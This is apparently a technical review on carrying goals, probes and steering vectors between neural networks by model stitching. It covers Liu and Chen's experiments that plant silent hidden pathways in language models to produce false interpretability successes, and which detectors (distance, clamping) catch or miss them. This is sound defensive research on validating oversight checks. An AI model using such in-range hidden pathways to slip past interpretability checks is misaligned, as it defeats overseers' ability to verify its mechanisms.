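*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) made the question testable by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). In one task, the models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they chose between "he" and "she" for a person such as a king.

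Each planted unit takes a direction $u$ in a later layer's input $z(x)$ and computes

$$a(x) = \max\big(0,\; u^\top z(x) - b\big), \qquad b = \max_{x \in \mathcal{P}} u^\top z(x) + \delta,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of test prompts and $\delta$ is a small positive margin. The unit is therefore silent on every test prompt and leaves the model's normal answers unchanged. It becomes active only if a swap pushes the later layer's input beyond its natural maximum in that direction.

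Liu and Chen used four kinds of pathway. The first consists of new units that are normally silent. The second adds extra input to one existing neuron, and the third spreads that input over 64 neurons. The fourth, "in-range", spreads it over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its usual range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

Liu and Chen can switch the pathways off, so they can identify false successes, where the swap gives the right answer with the pathways on and the wrong one with them off. Across 928 configurations, they ran 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-activation replacements, shifts along average differences and swaps found by distributed alignment search.

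### Distance and clamping

The obvious warning sign is an activation far from any natural one. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses this sign in a tool for studying reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses during training. The tool flags an intervention if the changed activation is unusually far from natural ones, and classifies it as pernicious if the effect is also large. Genuine successes can also have large effects, so effect size does not separate them from false ones.

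Liu and Chen tested several distance measures on successful interventions only and reported the AUROC, here the probability that a false success scores higher than a genuine one. On the pronoun task, two measures based on nearby natural activations had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance, because the false successes tended to be closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small shift change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task. Mahalanobis distance, the kind Nadaf uses, accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, and its AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.82.

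Their own method looks at what happens after the swap. For each later neuron, they record the range of its values on ordinary prompts with the same answer. They then rerun the swap with every neuron held within its range, and measure how much of the decision disappears. If $m$ is the margin between the two answers after the swap, $m_c$ the margin after clamping, and $M$ the typical margin on ordinary prompts, the score is

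$$\frac{\max\big(0,\; \operatorname{sign}(m)\,(m - m_c)\big)}{M}.$$

With $m = 4$, $m_c = 1$ and $M = 3$, the score is 1, so unnatural activity contributed as much as one full ordinary margin. A harmless change does not affect the later neurons and scores zero.

For the first three kinds of pathway, clamping reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 on every model. Success with the new silent units was almost guaranteed, since clamping switches them off in much the same way as Liu and Chen do to define a false success. In-range pathways are a harder test. Liu and Chen also tried a variant that first moves each later layer's activity towards similar natural activity and then clamps it. The AUROCs for in-range pathways were:

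| Model and task | Distance from nearby natural activations | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, verbs | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
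| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The projection helps on the three larger models, but it is no better than chance on Qwen2.5-7B's pronoun task. Individual figures are also fairly unstable. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware changed some AUROCs by up to 0.21, though the overall pattern held across random seeds.

### Optimised swaps and unmodified models

Distributed alignment search was especially prone to false successes. When Liu and Chen trained it on models containing any of the first three kinds of pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on the planted units. On the verb task, where the models' natural signal was stronger, the share was 0.2 to 7 per cent for GPT-2 but 47 to 76 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. The search selects for directions that give the right output, so it will use a hidden pathway if that is easier than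 using the model's normal computation.

Liu and Chen then barred the search from the site's 32 main directions of variation and from the direction that had worked in the unmodified model. On GPT-2's pronoun task, the search still succeeded in 12 to 26 per cent of cases, and these successes always came mainly through planted pathways. In the unrestricted search on GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89. When the penalty was added to the restricted search, however, nearly all the remaining successes were false.

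In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes from standard interventions had a clamping score above 1. Searches in Pythia-6.9B that excluded only one main direction produced 2,232 successes, none with a score above 1. This fits the view that genuine signals often spread over many directions, so success after excluding a few of them does not prove that the result is an illusion.

The exception was restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B. About 30 per cent of its successes on the verb task and 12 to 14 per cent on the pronoun task scored above 1 when one or four main directions were excluded. All of these came from swaps at the last token of the prompt. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the model's true mechanism and later layers may react to the clamping.

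The low rates elsewhere are reassuring about neurons driven outside their ranges, but they are almost no evidence about in-range pathways. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of false successes of the first three kinds, but at most 2.6 per cent of in-range false successes. The method also clamps only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it would miss pathways through attention or at other positions.

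### From one network to two

All of these experiments took place within single networks, so any conclusion we draw from them about a goal transported from one network to another is an inference.

The lookup table is even easier to build between two networks. Each network has its own alignment map, so the sender's activations can have codes that the receiver's activations never have. Every combination is then new, and the receiver no longer has to solve the task for the table to work. The sender only has to give different inputs different activations, which an untrained network can do.

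Swaps between networks are also more likely to create unnatural activations. If a network's activations form a box, swaps within that network stay inside it. But if the new network's person signal runs from −3 to 3 and the old one's from −1 to 1, a swapped value of 3 lands outside the old network's box. Each of Grant's alignment maps has only one overall scale, so it cannot correct such mismatches separately for each concept.

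Clamping can still be used on the old network's later layers, because the company can record their normal ranges. If the old "person" probe is linear and reads the mapped activation directly, though, there are no neurons in between to clamp. The company can instead split the probe's reading. Let $h$ be the mapped activation minus the old network's average activation, $w$ the probe's weights, and $P$ a projection onto the directions in which the old network's activations normally vary. Then

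$$w^\top h = w^\top P h + w^\top (h - P h).$$

Suppose the probe reports a person when this reading exceeds 0.5. If the reading is 0.8 and the second term contributes 0.6, only 0.2 comes from directions that the old network normally uses. The probe then reports a person because of a component that the old network would hardly ever produce.

### Controls for a swap test

The company should repeat the whole procedure, including fitting the map, with an untrained sender of the same design. If the untrained sender scores as well as the trained one, the company can't use the swap test to tell what the new network has learned. The map might still detect people correctly, but it would be doing the detection itself, so its reliability on new frames would depend on the few recordings used to fit it.

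Since no principle fixes the right amount of flexibility, the company should report results for a series of maps, from orthogonal to nonlinear, on both the trained and the untrained sender. The most convincing result is a simple map that works only with the trained sender. Limiting the size of a linear map's weights also helps. Sun and Toneva, for example, allow only linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector, so a map cannot amplify a faint leftover signal into a decisive one.

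Test swaps should involve people, aisles and lighting that were absent from the data used to fit the map. New pairings of familiar frames are not enough, just as new sentences with familiar names were not enough in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. The company should also repeat successful swaps in several contexts, since a hidden pathway may change the outcome in only some of them.

Downstream checks themselves need testing. Before relying on a clean result, the company can plant silent pathways, including in-range ones, in a copy of the old network, refit the map, and count how many false successes the check catches. For a linear probe that reads the map's output directly, the company can add weight to the probe along a direction that normally stays constant and see whether splitting the reading reveals the added weight.

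## Tests outside the training distribution and under adversarial search

Besides running swap tests, which alter a network's activations, the warehouse company can also change only what the cameras see. It then doesn't have to guess where either network stores a concept, and it can try the map on situations that were missing from the recordings.

### Breaking a correlation

The hybrid of a colour network and a digit network scored 99.9 per cent on images in which every digit had its usual background. To find out which cue it followed, a tester could freeze the stitcher and give each digit the background of a different digit. If the hybrid makes no errors of other kinds, the results in per cent would be:

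| Cue the hybrid follows | Correct, usual backgrounds | Correct, changed backgrounds | Answers matching the background, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Colour | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Colour in 70 per cent of images, shape in the rest | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The last column helps show why the hybrid gets unfamiliar combinations wrong. If it has substituted colour for shape, it should give the digit that usually goes with the background, whereas errors caused only by unfamiliarity would be scattered.

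In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis and colleagues ran a test of this kind on small photographs. They stitched a network trained on ten ImageNet classes into one trained on CIFAR-10, using images with added pixels whose colour identified the class. Neither network had seen such pixels in training. They then measured how closely the hybrid's predictions agreed with the receiver's, and calculated

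$$\text{excess agreement} = \text{agreement with the usual pixels} - \text{agreement with pixels permuted across classes}.$$

A hybrid that ignores the pixels has an excess of about zero. With ordinary stitching, the excess was positive for every training objective, including direct matching, and it was largest when each class's pixel also had a fixed position. The stitcher was using a cue that neither network had learned to use. Training the stitcher on images synthesised from the sender's activations greatly reduced the excess, often to nearly zero.

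The warehouse company can vary lamps and people independently, as in the swap test. If the transported goal still responds correctly, the map does not depend on the lamps, though it may depend on another cue that the company did not vary.

If the goal responds wrongly, the company can compare three readings of the same scenes:

| Old probe on the old network | Old probe on the mapped activation | New probe on the new network | Likely source of the fault |
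|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The map |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The new network, which may never have learned the concept |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right or wrong | The old network or its probe |

The new probe should be flexible, and it must be trained on scenes in which lamps and people vary independently, or it may learn to detect lamps too. If the map is at fault, refitting it on the varied scenes may be enough.

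### Oversampling the cases that matter

For rare situations, the company can list the distinctions its goal depends on, collect a fixed number of scenes for each, and report a separate error rate for each. There seems to be no published stitching experiment designed this way, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the company stages 400 scenes of each kind:

| Scene | Wrong readings | Error rate | Share of ordinary frames |
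|---|---|---|---|
| Empty aisle | 8 | 2% | 99.99% |
| Person standing | 6 | 1.5% | 0.0095% |
| Person crouching | 60 | 15% | 0.0005% |

The overall error rate, weighted by how often each scene occurs, is 2.00 per cent. It would still be 2.00 per cent if the map missed every crouching person.

Weighting errors by severity does not fully solve this. If a missed person has a weight of 1,000 and a false alarm has a weight of 1, false alarms add 0.020 per frame to the total and misses add only 0.0022. A company that minimised the total would work on the false alarms first. If it considers a 15 per cent miss rate unacceptable, it has to set a limit for that row in advance.

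Each row should report the error in the goal's reading. Similarity between activations is a poor substitute. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) took pairs of ImageNet classifiers and separated the images on which both gave the same answer from those on which their answers differed. By three of four measures, the activations were more similar when the answers differed. On the fourth, which compared each image's ten nearest neighbours, the typical difference was less than one neighbour. A company that looked for disagreements where activations were dissimilar would have missed most of them.

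Similarity scores for single inputs may still help the company decide which frames to inspect first. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) aligns many models in one shared space and scores each input by how tightly the models' activations for it cluster there. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) uses one vision model's activations to predict how well other models will agree on an input. For three different starting models, the predictions correlated with the measured agreement at 0.708 to 0.746, so they accounted for roughly half of its variation. That is enough to make a shortlist of frames for labelling, but the company should not skip a known hazard just because its predicted agreement is high.

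A low error rate in every row supports the map for the kinds of scene sampled, though how strongly depends on the number of independent scenes. When one row has a high error rate, the same three readings show where the fault is. In the example, the company would train a new probe on other crouching people and test it on these 400 scenes. If the new probe also misses 15 per cent, the fault is probably in the new cameras or network. If it misses 1 per cent, the information is there and the map is losing it.

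### Running the system in a closed loop

The recorded frames show only places the old robot went. When the stitched system drives, an error changes what the cameras see next, so the robot may reach positions that aren't in any recording.

Suppose each step adds an error $e$ and multiplies the existing error by $L$. After $H$ steps the total is

$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

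With $e = 0.01$ and $L = 1.1$, the error is 0.06 after five steps and 0.98 after 25. With $L = 0.8$, it never exceeds 0.05, because earlier errors shrink at each step. A test on single frames measures $e$ but not $L$.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* tested stitched networks in this way. Each world model has a frozen image encoder and a six-layer predictor, which takes the current activations and an action and predicts the next activations. A planner tries many action sequences, feeding the predictions back into the predictor for five imagined steps. It chooses a sequence whose predicted final activations are close to those of the goal image, takes the first actions, and plans again from new images. Prediction errors build up within each imagined sequence, and the new images partly correct them.

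The researchers joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small networks at the join and the output. They used two simulated navigation tasks. The table gives the share of successful runs:

| First half of predictor | Second half | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | DINOv2 (unstitched) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| SigLIP | SigLIP (unstitched) | 1.00 | 0.86 |
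| MAE | MAE (unstitched) | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

The names refer to the image encoders; MAE is the one trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The paper's text gives MAE's own rate on Wall as 0.66. All the rates are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 runs each. If so, the 95 per cent interval for a rate of 0.62 runs from about 0.48 to 0.74, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

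The success rate also depended on where the networks were joined. On Wall, the hybrid of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded in 30% of runs when joined after the first layer, 38% after the second and 62% after the third. Based on these scores, the researchers chose the third layer and used it for every other pair.

Each hybrid's score is its success rate divided by the product of the two original models' success rates. This overrates hybrids of weak models. The hybrid of SigLIP and MAE succeeded on Wall half the time, less often than either original, but its score is $0.50/(0.86 \times 0.56) = 1.04$. If two models each succeeded half the time, a hybrid that succeeded in a quarter of runs would get a perfect score of 1. For a replacement system, the receiver's own success rate is a better baseline.

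The study also compared the predictors' geometry by checking whether the same situations had the same nearest neighbours in each. During training, the MAE predictor became more similar to the DINOv2 predictor on most tasks. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations on Wall, the three transformer-based models had similar shapes. Yet hybrids with MAE in front almost never reached the goal, so similar geometry did not mean that one model's predictor could use another's activations for planning.

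Prediction loss was no better a guide. The researchers report that DINOv2's evaluation loss was about 100 times MAE's, although DINOv2 planned much better. Some of that gap may reflect the scale of the activations, since each model predicts its own encoder's output. Their explanation is that the planner treats distance between activations as distance from the goal. Writing $\hat J_{\text{pred}}$ for the planner's score of an action sequence, $\hat J_{\text{real}}$ for the score it would give if its predictions were perfect, and $J$ for the true distance from the goal, they split the error:

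$$|\hat J_{\text{pred}} - J| \;\le\; |\hat J_{\text{pred}} - \hat J_{\text{real}}| + |\hat J_{\text{real}} - J|.$$

Better prediction reduces only the first term. Suppose one plan ends in shadow, one metre from the goal, and another ends three metres from the goal in the same light as the goal image. If the activations respond strongly to light, a model that predicts both endings perfectly may still rank the second plan higher.

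The MAE model's weakness on Wall cannot fully explain the MAE failures, although the researchers consider it the main cause and argue that a small map cannot supply missing information. The unstitched MAE model solved 56 per cent of runs using the same first three layers, so their activations contained enough information for that success rate. The map, its training or the way the receiver handles the mapped activations must account for much of the fall to zero. Stitching the MAE predictor to itself with the same small networks would help to separate these causes. If that hybrid also failed, the training method would be the most likely cause.

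A high success rate shows that the system tolerates its own errors on the tasks tested. It is evidence that the goal detects people only if people appear in the runs and missing one makes a run fail. The company should test the system with simulated workers who walk into aisles at awkward moments, and compare the goal's reading at every time step with the simulator's record of who was there. After a failed run, it can replay the frames one at a time. Wrong readings on single frames point to the map or the new network, and the company can use the new probe to find out which. If every reading was right, the fault lies in the planning or driving.

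### Attacking a stitched network

An automatic search can look for faults that staged scenes and simulated runs miss because nobody anticipated them. The best-known kind looks for adversarial examples, which are inputs with a tiny change chosen to cause a wrong answer. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still gets right under such an attack. Training on attacked inputs makes networks more robust but usually lowers their accuracy on unaltered inputs.

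Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched robust and ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers together in every combination. When they trained the stitcher for ordinary accuracy, the hybrids were about as accurate as the original networks wherever the join was. However, hybrids with an ordinary sender lost all robust accuracy when the join came after the first few layers. Even hybrids of two robust networks lost it when the join was in the first half.

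Stitching a robust network to itself made it much less robust, though its ordinary accuracy rose. The sender and receiver were identical, so the added affine map alone caused this loss of robustness. A single self-stitch can therefore show that the map is at fault, not missing information in the sender.

They then trained the stitcher $T$ on attacked images as well. If $h_T$ is the stitched network, $\delta$ the attacker's change and $\alpha$ the weight on attacked images, the objective is

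$$\min_T\; \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(h_T(x), y) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(h_T(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

Two robust networks now kept both kinds of accuracy. With an ordinary sender and a robust receiver, some robustness survived at early joins, but none did from the middle of the network onwards. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the sender no longer supplies robust features by this depth. This inference is reasonable because the same training had worked when the sender was robust.

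In some of the failures, when $\alpha$ was 1 and the networks were hard to match, the stitcher learned a degenerate solution that put most images in one class. This gives a robust accuracy of about 10 per cent, because a network that always outputs "cat" classifies every cat image correctly, even under attack. Similarly, a transported goal that always reported a person would pass an attack test for missed people, so the company also has to count false alarms under attack.

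The 2026 version of *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* re-examined these pairs. Ordinary direct matching still made robust and non-robust networks look compatible. Training the stitchers on synthesised images instead revealed differences, and pairs of robust networks were consistently the most similar.

*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 image-classifier designs by testing whether attacks on one also fooled another. Changing the design affected the result more than changing the initial weights or training settings. If the same is true of robots, the company should do a more thorough adversarial search when its new network has a new design than when it has only retrained the old network.

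### Images built from one network's activations

A search can also start from an activation and find other images that produce it. Jones, Springer and colleagues developed a test of this kind in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (2022). In *a better index of similarity*, Jones explains it with two networks that recognise cats, one by their ears and the other by their tails. Photographs of cats usually show both, so the networks look similar. Adjusting a picture of a toucan until the tail network's activation matches its activation for a cat produces a toucan with a cat's tail, which the ear network does not respond to.

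Nine network designs had an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but their similarity was much lower on images adjusted in this way. The similarity rose as the networks became more robust, and Jones and colleagues suggested that robust networks tend towards one universal set of representations. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) independently proposed the same measure and also found that adversarial training made networks of different designs more alike.

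The later study by Klabunde and colleagues confirms part of this. Similarity rose with robustness on adjusted images in all three datasets, but on ordinary images it clearly rose only with the full ImageNet collection. As robustness increased, the networks' predictions for ordinary images agreed less often, even where their activations grew more alike. The researchers traced this to the final layer. When they replaced each robust network's final layer with a newly trained one, agreement rose above that of the original networks, although accuracy fell.

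A goal's probe has the same problem as that final layer, since two nearly identical activations can fall on different sides of its threshold. Retraining the probe might help, but it requires the labels the company was trying to do without.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used people as the second network. They adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations in a model as a natural image or sound. They kept a result only if its activations were far closer to the original's than those of random pairs of natural examples are to each other, and the model gave it the same label as the original. Twenty-two people sorted such images from five models into 16 categories, and another group did the same for five more models. People did little better than chance on images matched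 at a model's last layers, though each model recognised its own images as well as the originals.

Other models also mostly failed to recognise these images, which means that much of what each network ignored was specific to that network. Adversarial training made the images easier for both people and other models to recognise. But among 25 adversarially trained models, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable images, so testing a network against attacks does not replace checking what it ignores.

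In the warehouse, such a search could start from a frame of an occupied aisle. If some of the matching scenes show an empty aisle, the new network has merged occupied and empty aisles at that layer. Because the matches are close rather than exact, the company should confirm this by checking that a new probe cannot separate the scenes. If every match contains a person but the mapped reading is still wrong, the map is more likely at fault.

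The missing distinction may also survive at another layer. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* mapped network layers to recordings from neurons in a visual area of the brain. Combinations of two or three layers often predicted a neuron's responses better than a single layer did, and the best layers for natural images often differed from those for synthetic images.

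### Searching for disagreement

The most direct search looks for an input on which two systems give opposite answers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, created images that one model recognised as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. If $p_A(7)$ is the probability that model A gives to the presence of a 7, an image's score is

$$\min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}.$$

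Golan and colleagues searched for images that two digit classifiers label differently. They started from noise and adjusted each image to raise a score that is high only if each model is confident of its own digit and rejects the other's. They counted a score of at least 0.75 as a success, and ran the search for all 36 pairs of nine classifiers. Thirty people then judged 720 of the resulting images and 100 ordinary digits. The model that best predicted their judgments classifies an image by how well it could have generated that image as each digit, but no model explained the judgments fully.

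Many of the images looked like noise to people, especially those made from two conventional classifiers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) avoids this by searching among the outputs of an image generator, so the results stay closer to natural photographs. In earlier comparisons, robust networks had tended to model human judgment better than ordinary ones, but the newer work finds that robustness does not guarantee a match with human categories.

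The company can adapt the score to its goal. The old and new cameras differ, so it has to search over simulated scenes and render each one for both sets of cameras. For a scene $s$, let $p_{\text{old}}(s)$ be the old system's probability that a person is present and $p_{\text{map}}(s)$ the probability from the mapped activation. A search for lost people maximises

$$\min\{\,p_{\text{old}}(s),\; 1-p_{\text{map}}(s)\,\},$$

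and a second search, with the two roles exchanged, looks for false alarms. A scene with readings of 0.95 and 0.10 scores 0.90.

The two readings differ in any high-scoring scene, and the simulator's record shows which one is wrong. If the old system is right, the company can test a new probe on that scene and similar ones to determine whether the map is faulty or the new network cannot detect the person. If the old system is wrong, the search has found a flaw in the original goal.

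Failing to find such an image is weaker evidence. Golan and colleagues note that none exists if two models draw the same boundaries, but a search can also get stuck or never reach the right kind of scene. As with the planted pathways, the company can damage copies of the map in known ways, for example by erasing the person signal in dim aisles, and count how many of the faults the search finds. The result still applies only to scenes the simulator can produce and to a search of that strength, and an optimiser pursuing the goal itself may search harder.

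Inputs that separate two networks may not be the best ones for checking a map between them. Suppose a tester matches colours across two networks using only the distances between colours within each network, and tests nine hues evenly spaced around a ring. Moving every hue one place along the ring leaves all the distances unchanged, so the tester could not reject a map that sends each hue to its neighbour, even after measuring the same nine hues many more times.

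*More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) compared sets of nine colours on 93 representations from 12 vision models. Colours chosen to tell apart three theories of colour geometry did not necessarily identify the right correspondence. The models looked more alike on the set chosen to identify it, with the median distance between their representations falling from 0.555 to 0.101. In a warehouse whose left and right halves mirror each other, a map that swaps the two sides could likewise preserve every distance between scenes. The company would need some scenes that break the symmetry, such as a person in an aisle with a loading door at one end.

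## Moving probes and steering vectors between language models

Most published attempts to carry a concept from one existing network to another use language models. Researchers have moved probes and steering vectors (directions added to activations to change a model's behaviour in a chosen way). A few studies report results for each concept separately, and these results differ widely from the averages.

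### How the map changes a probe or a vector

Suppose an old model's probe computes $w^\top z + c$ from an activation $z$, and an affine map $T(x) = Wx + b$ turns the new model's activations into the old model's. Applying the old probe after the map gives

$$w^\top T(x) + c = (W^\top w)^\top x + (w^\top b + c).$$

The carried probe is therefore an ordinary linear probe on the new model, with direction $W^\top w$ and a shifted threshold.

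Transferring a steering vector $v$ from the old model requires a map in the other direction, $S(z) = Vz + d$. The constant $d$ cancels in the difference $S(z+v) - S(z) = Vv$, so the transferred vector is $Vv$.

Fitting $T$ by least squares makes the carried probe the best linear predictor of the old probe's reading from the new model's activations, on the text used for fitting. However, the concept has to vary in that text. The map's overall $R^2$, the share of variance it explains, is an average over directions, so a map with an $R^2$ of 0.5 could predict one concept's reading almost perfectly and another's not at all.

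### Results by dataset and language

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. The pairs were two Pythia models, two GPT-2 models, and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They trained the maps by direct matching on general web text, with a penalty that pushed the maps in the two directions to undo each other.

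Mapping the small Gemma model's activations into the large model's space and back raised the small model's next-word loss by less than 1 per cent. However, stitching the small model's early layers to the large model's later layers gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either the small model (2.52) or the large model (2.36) alone. The mapped activations had kept the information the small model needed, but the large model's later layers could not use it well.

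Chen and colleagues transferred probes between the Pythia models on eight datasets with yes-or-no labels, using probes built on a few features from a sparse autoencoder. Without retraining, the transferred probes beat randomly chosen features on most datasets but did badly on the code and language datasets. Retraining the probe on the same transferred features restored its performance, so the information had survived the transfer even though the original probe could no longer decode it correctly.

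The steering test tried to make the Gemma models answer English prompts in another language. Each vector was the average difference between activations on text in that language and on English text. The table gives the percentage of responses in the intended language, over 163 prompts:

| Language | 2b, own vector | 2b, vector from 9b | 9b, own vector | 9b, vector from 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
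| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Romanian | 40 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of all 20 languages | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

In the smaller model, the transferred vectors worked in 29 per cent of responses on average, but Danish, at 25 per cent, was the only language within ten points of that average. In six languages the transferred vector worked more than 80 per cent as often as the model's own vector, and in eleven it worked less than 30 per cent as often.

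Greek is the clearest case of a fault in the map. Each model's own Greek vector works well, so both models have a usable direction for Greek, but the vector transferred from the small model to the large one almost always fails.

For each language, Chen and colleagues divide the carried vector's success rate by that of the receiving model's own vector, and cap the ratio at 1. The ratios cluster near 0 and 1, but a ratio of 1 can be misleading. Romanian counts as fully transferred to the larger model even though the carried vector worked only about 1 per cent of the time, because the larger model's own vector never worked.

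The larger model's own vectors failed for nine languages that are consecutive in the alphabetical list of language codes, from French to Romanian. The same languages scored between 23 and 83 per cent in the smaller model. The failures look more like a fault in one batch of runs than a property of the languages, so the smaller model's results are probably more reliable.

Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in web text, which fits the regression account above. Steering towards general formatting instructions also transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the maps' training data lacked the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

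They also sorted autoencoder features by whether each one still responded after another model changed a sentence's content but kept its structure. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. A goal about people, harm or honesty would depend mostly on these meaning-related features.

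### The linear transferability hypothesis

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an affine map relates the activations of any two models that share a tokenizer and training data, because each model represents a projection of one universal set of features. Bello and colleagues fitted maps between the same two sizes of Gemma 2, using ten million tokens for the base models, and steered the larger model with vectors from the smaller one.

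Bello and colleagues tested the vectors on multiple-choice tasks about a model's preferences and conduct. For each question, they measured how much the model favoured one answer over the other, first with the larger model's own vector and then with the transferred one. The two sets of scores correlated highly and differed little on most tasks.

A high correlation here is weaker evidence than it seems. With no steering at all, both sets of scores come from the same model on the same questions, so they correlate perfectly. Suppose the unsteered scores have a standard deviation of 3, and each vector adds an unrelated effect with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation would still be

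$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 1^2} = 0.9.$$

Shifting every score by the same amount in the wrong direction would not change the correlation either. The small differences between the scores are better evidence, but a comparison with a random vector would show how small they need to be.

Bello and colleagues also tried to predict the small model's autoencoder features from the large model's with one linear map, and treated the remaining error of about 114 as low. If each of the 16,384 features has length 1, as is usual in such autoencoders, their combined norm is $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$, so the map left $(114/128)^2$, or 79 per cent, of the squared length unexplained. A linear map fitted to unrelated features of that length from 3,584 dimensions would leave about $1 - 3{,}584/16{,}384$, or 78 per cent, unexplained. The test pairs features by their arbitrary numbering in each autoencoder, so it would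 probably miss a real relationship, and its result neither supports nor refutes the hypothesis.

Evidence from other work is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) among studies that used linear maps to move steering vectors between models of different sizes. But Bello and colleagues point out that Oozeer and colleagues, who mainly used nonlinear maps, had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

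### Maps fitted on one kind of question

In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted linear maps from five "teacher" models to four smaller "students", mostly from different families. On questions that the teacher answered correctly and the student did not, they blended the mapped teacher activation into the student's. This corrected an average of 25.2 per cent of the student's errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 25.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

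Each of these rates is the best of 128 combinations of layers and blending strength for that pair. This favours the method, because even an arbitrary disturbance will sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one. On TruthfulQA, the map's $R^2$ had almost no correlation with the correction rate (−0.07), but the best $R^2$ for every pair lay between 0.62 and 0.68, a range too narrow to rule out a relationship.

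The more important result for a transported goal comes from changing the type of question. Armstrong and colleagues fitted each map on 200 questions from one set and tested it on 100 from each:

| Map fitted on | Mean $R^2$ on the same set | Mean $R^2$ on the other set |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.34 | −3.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.26 | −1.73 |

$R^2$ was negative in both directions for all 20 pairs, which means that the maps did worse than always predicting the average activation. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy orthogonal parts of the activation space.

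A simpler possible explanation is that the map predicts variation within the new set as well as before but misplaces the set's average. Misplacing the average by $m$ standard deviations lowers $R^2$ by $m^2$, so an error of about two standard deviations is enough to turn 0.34 into −3.83. Subtracting each set's own average before testing would distinguish the two explanations. If only the average is wrong, unlabelled examples of the new kind would be enough to correct it. Under either explanation, a map that looks adequate on one kind of input can put every activation from another kind on the wrong side of a probe's threshold.

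### Maps between many layers

The studies above map one layer to one layer. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, introduce MATCHA, which builds each layer of the receiver from a mixture of the sender's layers:

$$\hat z_\ell = G\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}(x)\,x_j\Big), \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}(x) = 1.$$

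Here $x_j$ is the sender's activation at layer $j$, and $G$ is a small nonlinear network shared by all layers. The weights $\alpha_{\ell j}$ depend on the input, so a carried probe no longer has one fixed direction in the sender.

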